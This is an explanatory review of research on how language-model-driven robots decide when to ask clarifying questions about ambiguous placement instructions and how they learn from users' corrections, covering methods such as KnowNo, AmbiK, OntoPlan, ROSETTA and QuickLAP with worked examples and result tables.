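The best-known method for deciding when a robot should ask is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues introduced in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023). It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that replaces a single best guess with a set of possible answers. The set is large enough to include the correct answer at a rate the designer chooses. KnowNo works as follows:

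1. An LLM receives the instruction and a list of the objects the robot has detected. It writes several possible next actions, each labelled with a letter.
2. The LLM answers a multiple-choice question about which action is best, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter. Comparing single letters prevents a long option from scoring badly just because it has more words.
3. Before anyone uses the robot, the designers collect N example tasks with known correct answers, called the calibration set. For each task they calculate 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the correct option.
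4. The designers choose an acceptable error rate ε. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of the N scores, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
5. For a new instruction, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option survives, the robot carries it out. If several survive, it asks the user to choose.

With a calibration set of 19 tasks and an error rate of 20%, q is the 16th smallest score. If that score is 0.75, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 25%. A robot that gives 60% to its own left and 40% to the user's left would keep both options and ask, but it would act if the split were 80% and 20%.

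The guarantee is

P(the correct option survives) ≥ 1 − ε.

The guarantee doesn't require the LLM's probabilities to be accurate. If the LLM is often wrong with high confidence, the calibration scores rise, the threshold admits more options, and the robot asks more often. The guarantee does require the new tasks to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, so a robot calibrated on fetching drinks has no guarantee for arranging a table. It also requires the correct action to be among the options.

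A surviving option satisfies the user only if two more conditions hold. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) points out that KnowNo assumes the user always answers correctly. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) points out that KnowNo also assumes the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses.

The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks. A robot with a target error rate of 20% could misread every instruction like "as far left as possible" and still meet that target if such instructions are rare and it handles the others well.

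KnowNo accounts for how probable each option is but not how bad a mistake would be. Given the three readings of "as far left as possible" and the threshold of 0.25, it keeps "clearly left" and "the nearer the edge the better" and discards "at the edge". The robot then asks the user to choose between two readings that lead to the same spot, when the discarded reading was the only one for which the answer would matter. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, mention a later extension of KnowNo by Lidard and colleagues that also considers the risk of choosing the wrong action.

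### Fitting a placement into a short list

Sun and colleagues criticise KnowNo for overlooking vagueness. KnowNo suits an instruction such as "Pick up the apple" when there are three apples, because each apple is a separate option and exactly one is correct. The spots along a table don't divide naturally into separate options.

If an LLM lists four distances from the edge of the table, such as 0, 5, 10 and 20 cm, the user's preferred distance may not be among them. If it lists 5, 6 and 7 cm, the probability is split among three options, and the robot may ask about a difference the user can't see. Whether the robot asks therefore depends partly on how closely the LLM happened to space the distances.

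One remedy is to build the list from results instead of wordings. The planner would find the best spot for each reading and merge readings that the same spot satisfies equally well. In the table scene, this leaves two options, 0.40 m with probability 0.8 and 0.45 m with probability 0.2. With the threshold of 0.25, the robot would no longer ask its useless question. It would still ignore users who mean "at the edge", so it would also need to weigh how bad each mistake would be.

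Conformal prediction can also produce a range of positions instead of a list. The designers would ask people to show where they want objects and record how far each choice is from the robot's prediction. If the 16th smallest of 19 of these distances is 6 cm, the range covers every position within 6 cm of the prediction, and it contains the spot the user wants at least 80% of the time, under the same conditions as before. The robot would ask only if the range includes spots the user might reject.

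A fixed range of 6 cm can't show which instructions the robot should ask the user about, because it is equally wide for all of them. The designers could fix this by having the LLM write several preference functions for each instruction and dividing each error by the spread of the resulting placements. The range would then widen when the functions disagree. Someone would still have to decide how wide the range must be before the robot asks.

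### Whether robots ask about the right instructions

AmbiK tests whether language models can tell which instructions need a clarifying question. It contains 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. Each pair has a clear version and an ambiguous one that differs by as few words as possible. For example, in a kitchen with both a ceramic and a glass mug, "pour it into a ceramic mug" is paired with "pour it into a mug".

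Ivanova and colleagues sort the ambiguous versions by the kind of knowledge needed to resolve them. When the choice depends on human preferences (42% of pairs), as with the mug, the robot should always ask. The other pairs depend on common-sense knowledge (42.5%), such as using a toaster to toast bread, or safety (15.5%), such as using a microwave-safe plate. The robot should settle most of the common-sense and safety cases itself, because people expect a helper to know such things.

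"As far left as possible" could belong to any of these types. Whether the user wants room for a laptop is a matter of preference, and whether a box of glasses should stay clear of the edge is a matter of common sense or safety. How many centimetres count as clear of the edge doesn't fit any of the types well.

The experiments compared five methods. Three of them, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, use conformal prediction. LAP also multiplies each option's score by an estimate of whether the action is possible. LofreeCP doesn't need access to the model's probabilities and relies on how often the model repeats an answer and how similar its answers are. In the Binary method, the model gives one answer and labels it certain or uncertain. The fifth method never asks the user. The researchers calibrated the conformal prediction methods on 100 examples with a target of 80% and tested all five methods on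 800.

The table gives the share of tasks in which a method kept more than one option, which counts as asking.

| Method and model | Clear tasks | Tasks that depend on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 100% |
| KnowNo with GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo with Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% |
| LAP with Llama-3-8B | 8% | 8% |
| LofreeCP with GPT-4 | 22% | 18% |
| LofreeCP with Llama-3-8B | 75% | 77% |

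Some combinations asked often and others never did, but none of them asked much more about the unclear tasks than about the clear ones. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current models would do.

A second measure is the share of pairs in which a method labeled the clear version certain and the unclear one uncertain. The Binary method did this in at most 17% of pairs. For the other methods, the paper's text and table don't match. The text reports figures below 10% for every method except LofreeCP, while the table lists KnowNo at 40% and LofreeCP at 44% with Llama-3-8B. Even at the higher figures, the methods would have missed the difference in more than half of the pairs.

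KnowNo's options were also poor. With GPT-4, the options it kept contained 9% of the intended action's keywords for clear tasks and 2% for preference tasks, compared with 69% and 33% for the Binary method. Keywords are a rough measure, but scores this low suggest that the correct action was often missing from the options, in which case no question about those options could identify it.

KnowNo did much better on its own dataset of 300 simpler tasks, with only three or four objects in each scene. Ivanova and colleagues measured a success rate of 79%, compared with 87% in the original study. In their rerun, KnowNo asked for help in 85% of tasks, although only 170 of the 300 are ambiguous. If the rerun covered all 300 tasks, at least 85 of the 130 clear ones led to a needless question.

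CLARA (2023), by Park, Lim and colleagues, looks for inconsistency instead of calibrating probabilities. (An unrelated system from November 2026 has the same name.) According to *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), CLARA reorders the objects in the scene description and checks whether the LLM still proposes the same actions. If the actions change, CLARA treats the command as unclear and asks for the missing details. CLARA's dataset divides 1,639 commands into clear, ambiguous and impossible ones.

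The same check could detect an unstable reading of a placement instruction, but like Mo's uncertainty score, it would miss a reading that is wrong every time.

Ivanova and colleagues object to what CLARA's dataset counts as ambiguous. The dataset includes commands such as "cook something delicious", which a robot can satisfy in many ways without asking. Such a command is underspecified, and a user with no particular dish in mind may be more annoyed by the question than by any edible dish the robot cooks.

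### Separating unclear instructions from impossible ones

A robot may hesitate because it doesn't understand the user or because it can't do what the user wants. Yuan and colleagues designed a system that responds differently in each case. The system draws several candidate movements from a policy trained on demonstrations. A learned model predicts the camera images that each movement would produce, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence. The vision-language model then chooses the outcome that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above."

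Conformal prediction turns the model's probabilities into a set of options. If the set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to intervene and uses the corrections to improve the policy. A spoken answer takes the user far less effort than correcting the robot's movements, so a robot that asks for intervention when a question would be enough wastes the user's effort.

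The robot consults the model several times during a task, and each choice affects what it sees next. Single decisions are therefore not independent, as the usual calibration requires. Yuan and colleagues solve this by treating a whole task as one calibration example, with the score

1 − the lowest probability that the model gave to any acceptable option at any step.

If the model rates even one acceptable option as very unlikely, the whole task gets a high score, and high scores make the final sets larger. Counting every acceptable option, instead of only the most likely one, keeps the model from guessing a preference that the user didn't state.

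Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous scenarios over earlier methods that rely on the model's judgement without calibration. The approach would also help if a user insisted on a spot the arm can't reach, because every candidate movement would fall short and the robot could report that the spot is out of reach.

Describing the outcomes in words would be less helpful when the question is how far left the user meant. "The robot puts the box near the left edge" fits a box 2 cm from the edge and one 10 cm from it. If both placements get the same description, neither the model nor the user can choose between them. The descriptions would have to include distances, or the robot would have to show the user the predicted images.

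### Choosing what to ask

Once a robot has decided to ask, it needs a question that narrows the possibilities and that the user can answer easily. Terashima and colleagues combine these aims for requests such as "Bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. They measure how much a question about an attribute, such as colour, narrows the choice by its information gain,

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a).

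H(C) is the uncertainty (entropy) about which object in the set C the user wants, and H(C | a) is the average uncertainty left after the user answers a question about attribute a. With four equally likely mugs, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If two mugs are red and two are blue, asking about colour removes 1 bit. If each mug has a different word printed on it, asking about the word removes both bits.

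When several attributes tie, the system chooses the one people remember most easily. To find out which, Terashima and colleagues showed photographs of objects to 1,200 people, who closed the picture and then ranked the object's features. Printed text or colour came first in five of the six categories. Shape came first in the sixth, soft toys, which had no text. Size came last in every category.

In the main test, participants answered one question from each of three methods and ranked the questions by how easy they were to answer. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model, generated the questions for all three methods.

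| How the system chose its question | Correct object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, then the survey ranking | 88.5% | 1.36 |
| The model asked whatever it liked | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model chose one attribute itself | 73.7% | 1.97 |

The test didn't include a version with information gain alone, so it doesn't show how much the survey ranking contributed. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. For a shelf of books, the third method asked which colour the user wanted, while the first asked, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" The first method's question also tells the user which answers the robot can use. The researchers also selected scenes in which one well-chosen question could identify the object, and left out objects that the model failed to detect.

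Information gain works well for choosing between objects because bringing one wrong drink is about as bad as bringing another. But it can mislead a robot that is choosing between readings. The table compares three yes-or-no questions about "as far left as possible", using the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

| Question | Information gain | Rise in expected satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mean "the nearer the edge the better"? | 1.00 bit | 0 |
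| Do you mean "clearly left"? | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Do you mean "at the edge"? | 0.72 bits | 0.10 |

A robot that maximised information gain would ask the first question, even though the best placement would be 0.40 m whatever the user answered. The third question gains the least information, but it is the only one that can change the plan. For placements, a robot should therefore rank questions by the value of asking and, when questions nearly tie, choose the one that is easiest to answer.

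### A person's replies compared with a fixed reply

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *OntoPlan*, compared what happens when a robot gets an answer and when it has to guess. In their planning system, also called OntoPlan, an LLM interprets the instruction and looks up objects in a structured model of the building, and a conventional planner works out the steps. They gave the system ten ambiguous instructions in a simulated house. In one condition a person answered its questions, and in the other every question received the same automatic reply, which told it to stop asking and make reasonable assumptions.

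| Outcome | Automatic reply | A person's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The system produced a plan | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The robot could carry out the plan | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The plan reached the intended goal | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

With the automatic reply, seven plans would have run without a fault and produced the wrong result.

Most of the instructions depended on facts that only the user knew. Given "Bring the book I was reading yesterday from the living room to my room", the robot couldn't tell by looking which of the three books in the living room or which of the four bedrooms the user meant. It asked about both, got answers, and succeeded. The large improvement therefore applies to instructions with a definite answer that the robot can't observe. It doesn't show that asking would help as much with "far left", where the user may have no exact spot in mind.

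In two of the eight successes, the correct answer wasn't among the options the robot offered. When the user asked for the thing that broke during cooking, the robot suggested a kitchen drawer or a vegetable basket, and the user replied that it was the oven. For a pair of shoes, the robot asked which closet they belonged in, and the answer was a bookshelf. Both tasks succeeded because the user could reply freely, and would have failed with a strict multiple-choice question.

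The user's answer may also fail to resolve the ambiguity. One instruction mentioned the pillows in John's room, and the robot assumed that this room was the playroom. The user answered that John's room was a bedroom, but the house had several bedrooms, and the plan failed.

Ten instructions are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. The paper also reports no experiments with human subjects, so the answers probably came from someone who knew the intended goals. Ordinary users might give less precise answers.

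Nam and colleagues also tried ten impossible requests, and in nine the system asked about the problem. For example, when the user wanted a book from another floor but had ruled out the stairs, the system explained that every route used them. In the tenth, the user asked it to turn on a book, and it planned to turn on a lamp instead.

### What a question costs

People don't ask each other for clarification very often. According to research that Ivanova and colleagues cite, clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of interactions in which one person follows another's instructions. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo, it asked for clarification on 85% of its tasks, and a robot that asks that often would be tiring to live with.

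The same calculation can include the burden of interrupting the user. If the user would give up 0.15 of satisfaction to avoid a question, the robot should ask about the frame of reference at even odds (a gain of 0.40) but not about degree (a gain of 0.10). An answer is worth more if it also applies to later instructions. If a user says that "left" always means their own left, the robot should remember this and not ask again. Aliasghari and Nejat mention an earlier system that searches past conversations to avoid repeating questions.

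Zhang, Nan and colleagues (2026) built *CIRRA* for household robots that receive a new instruction while still busy with an earlier one. If the new instruction doesn't match exactly one of the robot's skills, or leaves out where to act, CIRRA offers the user a short list of possibilities and never fills in the missing detail itself. This cautious rule leads to fewer wrong actions but more questions for the user.

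CIRRA made the right decision in 74.2% of 120 written test episodes, 21 of which called for a question. Most of its 31 errors were unnecessary questions, so it asked in at least 16 of the 99 episodes that didn't need one. These errors came mainly from the small language model that interpreted the instructions, and replacing it with a larger one raised the score to 91.6%. Asking an extra question is usually better than dropping an object or cleaning the wrong room. But under its rule, CIRRA probably wouldn't ask about "Place object A as far left of the table as possible", because the instruction states both an action and a location.

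Preparing a good question also takes time. Aliasghari and Nejat's system responds to vague requests such as "Help me with the laundry" by suggesting specific tasks. It observes which jobs a user does alone and which ones they give to the robot, then estimates what each job requires, such as reaching high or bending down. The system scores each possible task for its relevance to the situation and for how well it fits the user's habits, then multiplies the two scores.

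In three laundry scenarios with ten trials each, at least one of the top two suggestions was helpful and matched the user's habits in 9, 10 and 10 trials. Generating the suggestions took 56 to 76 seconds on average, which may be too long for someone who only wants a sock picked up. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but succeeded in 8, 10 and 7 trials. The researchers judged the suggestions themselves and have not yet run a user study.

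Wrong answers reduce the value of a question further. Suppose users answer "Your left or mine?" incorrectly one time in ten. A robot that follows the answer then scores 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72, still much better than the 0.40 it gets by guessing at even odds. But a robot that was already 90% sure of the viewpoint would gain nothing by asking, because it would score 0.72 anyway. Wrong answers are a risk here because what "yours" and "mine" mean depends on who is speaking. Asking "The end by the window or the end by the door?" avoids this problem.

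Asking can do harm when the user hasn't decided what they want. If the robot asks, "Do you want it right at the edge?", some people who would have been happy with 0.40 m may say yes because the question suggests it. The robot then places the object at 0.45 m, where half of all placements fail. If about 31% of the users who don't mean "at the edge" answer this way, their losses cancel the entire 0.10 benefit of asking.

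AmbiK can't measure this effect because each of its ambiguous tasks has exactly one interpretation the user intended. OntoPlan's ten instructions also had fixed goals, so neither test includes a user who makes up a preference on the spot.

The risk is smaller for questions about permission or purpose, such as "Do you need the space for something?", than for questions about distances in centimetres. A user who can't name a distance may still see at once that the box on the table is too close to the edge.

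## Correcting the robot after it has acted

After the robot has placed an object, the user can judge that one placement and only needs to say or show how it differs from what they wanted.

On the one-metre table, a robot that knows only the words "as far left as possible" puts the object 0.40 m left of the centre. Suppose the user then says "further left". Nobody who meant "clearly left" would say this, because 0.40 m is already clearly left. The other shares of users given below are invented.

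| Reading | Probability before the comment | Share who would say "further left" | Probability after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clearly left" | 0.3 | 0% | 0 |
| "The nearer the edge the better" | 0.5 | 20% | 0.33 |
| "At the edge" | 0.2 | 100% | 0.67 |

The best placement is now 0.45 m. The original instruction didn't distinguish between the last two readings, but a user who meant one would react differently to a box 10 cm from the edge than a user who meant the other. If the user says nothing, that is also evidence, because it would rule out "at the edge".

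In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), users watch one robot movement and say how it should differ. The method assumes that they prefer the change they ask for to others they could have asked for. For example, if a user says "further left", it assumes they would rather have the robot move a box further left than turn it round.

### How ROSETTA turns comments into rewards

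Srivastava, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, built a system that rewrites a robot's reward function after each comment. It starts with a simulated robot that has already learned a task. A person, called the annotator, watches a video of the robot and comments in ordinary words. The system then works as follows:

1. **Grounding.** The language model GPT-4o receives images of the attempt, the positions of the objects and the earlier comments. It summarises what the robot did, rewrites the comment more clearly and states the new goal in one sentence. For example, one annotator asked "can it start further back?" and later said "no, get it to the center". GPT-4o combined these into a request to push the ball to the centre of the target while still starting further back.
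2. **Staging.** GPT-4o divides the goal into stages and describes what the robot should earn a reward for at each one.
3. **Coding.** A second model, o1-mini, writes the reward as code. Follow-up questions about geometry and reward design prompt it to revise the code, which produces several variants.
4. **Training.** The simulated robot learns by trial and error from up to three variants.
5. **Judging.** The annotator watches the resulting videos, chooses a favourite and rates it against the previous video. The next comment builds on that favourite.

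In one sequence, a robot first pushed a ball to a target. The annotator then asked it to push the ball to the right on the table, "but as far as the robot is able to". GPT-4o rewrote this as "Push the ball as far to the right on the table as possible." In the next video, the robot pushed the ball all the way to the right, and the annotator's rating gave a satisfaction score of 87.5.

The rewriting changed the meaning of "possible". In the annotator's words, the limit is what the robot can do, while in the rewritten goal it could be the table. Suppose the arm can only push the ball to within 20 cm of the right edge. A robot that stops there has done all it can, but a reward that treats the edge as the target would count the ball as 20 cm short. If the robot can hit the ball hard enough to roll it off the table, the annotator's wording might allow that, but the rewritten goal rules it out.

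The score of 87.5 doesn't show which limit the annotator had in mind. On this scale, 50 means no more satisfied than with the previous video and 100 is the maximum, so 87.5 means the annotator rated the increase in satisfaction 4 out of 5. The robot was doing a different task in the previous video, so almost any long push to the right would have been an improvement.

### What the ROSETTA study found

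Srivastava and colleagues collected 116 comments in 35 sequences across five simulated environments. Annotators were more satisfied after 86% of the comments. On average, the trained robots met the success condition in the generated code 87% of the time. Only five annotators provided the comments and ratings. They rated their favourite of several videos, which probably raised the scores.

A success rate measures how often the robot achieves the goal in the code, even if that goal is wrong. The annotators' favourite option had the highest success rate in only 66% of cases. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes more generally that generated reward code can work exactly as written and still miss the intended behaviour if the variables it can use leave out something important.

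The study also compared ROSETTA with Eureka and Text2Reward, two earlier systems in which a language model writes reward code. Satisfaction was 33% higher with ROSETTA. According to the project page for *ROSETTA*, about 80% of the comments changed what the task required, and Eureka and Text2Reward did poorly on these because they assume a fixed goal. Both matched or beat ROSETTA on corrective comments, where the user wants the same task done better.

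If a robot misreads an instruction and puts the box at the wrong end of the table, its reward function must be given a new goal, even though the user may think they are repeating the same request. "No, the other end" is therefore more like the comments that changed the task, where ROSETTA had the advantage.

### Combining a push with a phrase

ROSETTA has to retrain the robot after every comment. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that learns from a physical correction and a spoken phrase given at the same time. In the paper's main example, a user steers a semi-autonomous car away from traffic cones and says "Stay away!"

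The phrase doesn't specify what to stay away from or by how much. The steering movement shows a definite path but not the reason for it. The user might have wanted to avoid the cones, change lanes or drive closer to a puddle. Each signal can help narrow down what the user meant by the other.

QuickLAP gives every feature of the situation, such as the distance to the cones, a weight that represents how much the user cares about it. When the user intervenes, one call to a language model identifies the features that the phrase concerns. A second call estimates how each weight should change and how confident the model is. QuickLAP then updates the weight θᵢ of each feature i:

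new θᵢ = old θᵢ + (vᵢ · ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢ · vᵢ + 1).

- ΔΦᵢ is how much the push changed the feature.
- μᵢ is the change in weight that the language model infers from the phrase.
- vᵢ is the uncertainty of that inference.
- Λᵢ is how strongly the robot holds on to the old weight. It is low for features the phrase concerns and high for the rest.

If the model is confident, vᵢ is close to 0 and the weight changes by about μᵢ. If it is very unsure, vᵢ is large and the weight changes by about ΔΦᵢ / Λᵢ, which depends on the push.

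Suppose a user pushes the gripper left and accidentally drags it towards themselves as well. The push changes the "leftward distance" feature by 0.3 and the "nearness to the user" feature by 0.4. The weights change as follows, using invented values for the language model's output.

| What the user says | Change in weight of leftward distance | Change in weight of nearness to the user |
|---|---|---|
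| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| "Not there!" (both features relevant: Λ = 1, v = 4, μ = 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| "Further left!" (distance: Λ = 1, v = 0.25, μ = 0.8; nearness: Λ = 100, v = 4, μ = 0) | 0.70 | 0.004 |

From the push alone, the robot learns mainly that the user wants the box closer to them. Adding "Not there!" barely helps, but adding "Further left!" almost removes the accidental part. However, when the phrase is clear, most of the change comes from the language model's estimate of μᵢ and little from the push. The model can consider the size of the push when it makes this estimate, but the formula doesn't require it to.

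### The QuickLAP user study

Fifteen non-experts used a steering wheel and their voices to teach a simulated car. Each used three methods: one that learned only from the steering, one that gave the language model the steering as input but updated the weights only from the model's interpretation of what the person said, and the full QuickLAP method. The error measures how far the learned weights were from the correct ones.

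| Measure | Steering only | Phrase only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understandability | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaboration | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Overall preference (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than steering only (p = 0.040) and phrase only (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than steering only. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant.

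In the driving study with non-experts, QuickLAP's error was 21% lower than with steering only, while Abi Nader and colleagues report reductions of over 70% in simulation. The simulated users' phrases corresponded directly to the robot's features. In a simulated robot-arm task, learning from phrases alone worked about as well as QuickLAP (errors of 0.043 and 0.044), but learning from pushes alone gave an error of 0.102. A pilot study in which 12 expert users corrected a robot arm showed a similar pattern. The non-experts in the driving study often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't exactly match any feature, and the physical correction then mattered more.

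One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, and QuickLAP balanced the two signals well enough to avoid learning the wrong preference. But the study did not systematically test contradictory corrections.

Before each round, participants watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so the study shows how well people can convey a goal they already know. A user who works out what "far left" should mean only after seeing the box may give less consistent corrections.

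### Judging distance and stability separately

QuickLAP relies on a list of features that the designers wrote in advance. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities themselves. An annotator watches two attempts at a task and decides which is better on each quality, such as speed, safety or careful placement. The system trains a single reward model r so that

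P(annotators prefer attempt A to B on quality q) = σ(r(A, q) − r(B, q)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The robot's policy then learns from past attempts labelled with their scores on these qualities. When someone uses the robot, they can request a high score on each quality.

An instruction to place a box "as far left as possible" can force a trade-off between distance and stability. Suppose one box hangs over the left edge and another stands safely 10 cm further in. An annotator who has to choose one might pick the second, and a reward model trained on that choice could wrongly learn to favour boxes further from the edge. If the annotator judges distance and stability separately, they can record that the first box is further left and the second is more stable.

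Torne and colleagues saw a similar problem in a simulated task of putting two objects into containers. Policies trained on a single overall preference arranged the objects correctly but often failed because they dropped them from too high. Across four tasks with a real robot, freeform preferences improved performance by an average of 38 percentage points over the next-best method.

The method can also combine qualities that never occur together in the demonstrations. In a simulated task with two pegs, the demonstrations for the right peg were all slow, but the robot learned to place a nut there quickly after seeing fast demonstrations for the left peg. A robot might similarly learn to make placements that are both extreme and stable, where physics allows.

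Someone still has to decide how much of each quality to request, which Torne and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. On the one-metre table, moving the object from 0.40 m to 0.45 m puts it further left but halves the chance of a successful placement. Separate scores show this trade-off, but not which option the user would accept.

Annotators also need time to give such detailed feedback. In a task of moving toast onto a plate, they gave about five labels to each of 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 different labels in all. Torne and colleagues report that this was about 50% faster per label than collecting single preferences. If each label took half as long, five labels would still take two and a half times as long as a single preference.

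Annotators asked for different things as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether it made each fold at all, and only later considered wrinkles and alignment. People may not think to mention finer requirements until the robot has met the basic ones.

### When the first attempt can't be undone

A robot that expects corrections should start with a placement that the user can still change. Suppose it first places the object at 0.40 m and moves it to 0.45 m if the user says "further left". With the shares from the first table of this section, the average score rises from 0.70 to about 0.77. Asking beforehand would raise the score to 0.80 if everyone answered correctly. However, the question would interrupt every user, while only 30% would need to correct the robot.

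The average stays below 0.80 because some users who say "further left" mean "the nearer the edge the better". Their score falls from 0.80 to 0.45 because they can't tell from looking at the box that the arm is unreliable closer to the edge. The robot should warn them before it moves the object.

Starting at 0.45 m would be worse, because half of the placements there fail before the user can comment, and a correction after the glass has broken is too late. Even a correction during the movement may come too late. In the QuickLAP studies, recording a phrase, transcribing it and running the language model twice took roughly 3 to 6 seconds, while a glass that slips off a 75 cm table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

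A preview lets the user judge a specific action before the robot can damage the object. ROSETTA's annotators did something similar when they commented on simulated videos. In a separate test, Srivastava and colleagues transferred policies trained in simulation to a real arm that rearranged three cubes. Across four sequences of two comments each, the average success rate was 72.5% after the first comment and 80% after the second. They saw no loss of performance from the transfer, although, according to the project page, this assumes the system has located the objects correctly.

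These results suggest that previews are practical, but the study didn't test whether they prevent bad placements. Small errors also matter much less for cubes in the middle of a table than for a glass near the edge, where a simulation error of a centimetre could make an unsafe placement look safe.

Text2Interaction could show a preview without training a new policy, because its transition model already predicts where the object will end up. The robot could draw the predicted box on a photograph of the table and let the user drag it. This would show whose left the user meant and how large a margin they wanted, if the drawing is accurate enough to show differences of a few centimetres.

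### When a correction is vague or applies too widely

The correction "further left" gives a direction but no distance. If the robot moves the box 1 cm each time, the user may have to repeat the correction many times, and if the robot moves it 10 cm, the box may fall. If the user moves the box by hand, this shows the robot the exact spot but not why the user chose it.

A user's comment may also not make clear which part of a request matters most. In the ROSETTA study, an annotator asked the robot to push a ball on the table next to the bin instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up anyway, because the generated reward was mainly for getting it to a particular point. The annotator preferred a video of a gentle push that never got the ball to that point and had a success rate of 0. Pushing the ball mattered more to the annotator than where it ended up.

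Old goals can also return. After the robot pushed the ball far to the right, the same annotator asked for the best spinning motion it could manage. GPT-4o's new goal again included pushing the ball to the original target, and the satisfaction score was 75. The annotator then suggested just rotating the ball, but the goal still included the target and the score fell to 50. The robot spun the ball in place only after the annotator told it to stop pushing the ball to the target, and the score rose to 100.

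The grounding step still helped overall. Without it, the satisfaction score for comments that depended on context fell from 80 to 68. The later steps often returned the old reward when a comment was unclear.

Errors in the code can also carry over from one round to the next. In one case, o1-mini set a target 10 cm above an apple, and the robot happened to learn the task anyway. The next version kept the error, and the robot repeatedly tried to pick up the apple without lowering its gripper far enough. A user who asks for a small change might not expect the robot to fail because of an earlier error.

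A clear correction may not show how widely it applies. If a user moves a glass away from the edge of a table, the robot could learn to do the same with only that glass, with all fragile objects or with everything on the table. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) studies this problem when a robot learns from which of two attempts a user prefers. For example, if the larger box in every comparison is also red, a reward model may learn to give red boxes higher scores even though the user cares about size.

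They let users add a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". The resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed, and policies trained with them performed up to twice as well on new tasks. For the glass, "because somebody might knock it off" would suggest leaving a margin for other fragile objects too. "Because I need the space for my laptop" would apply only until the user puts the laptop away.
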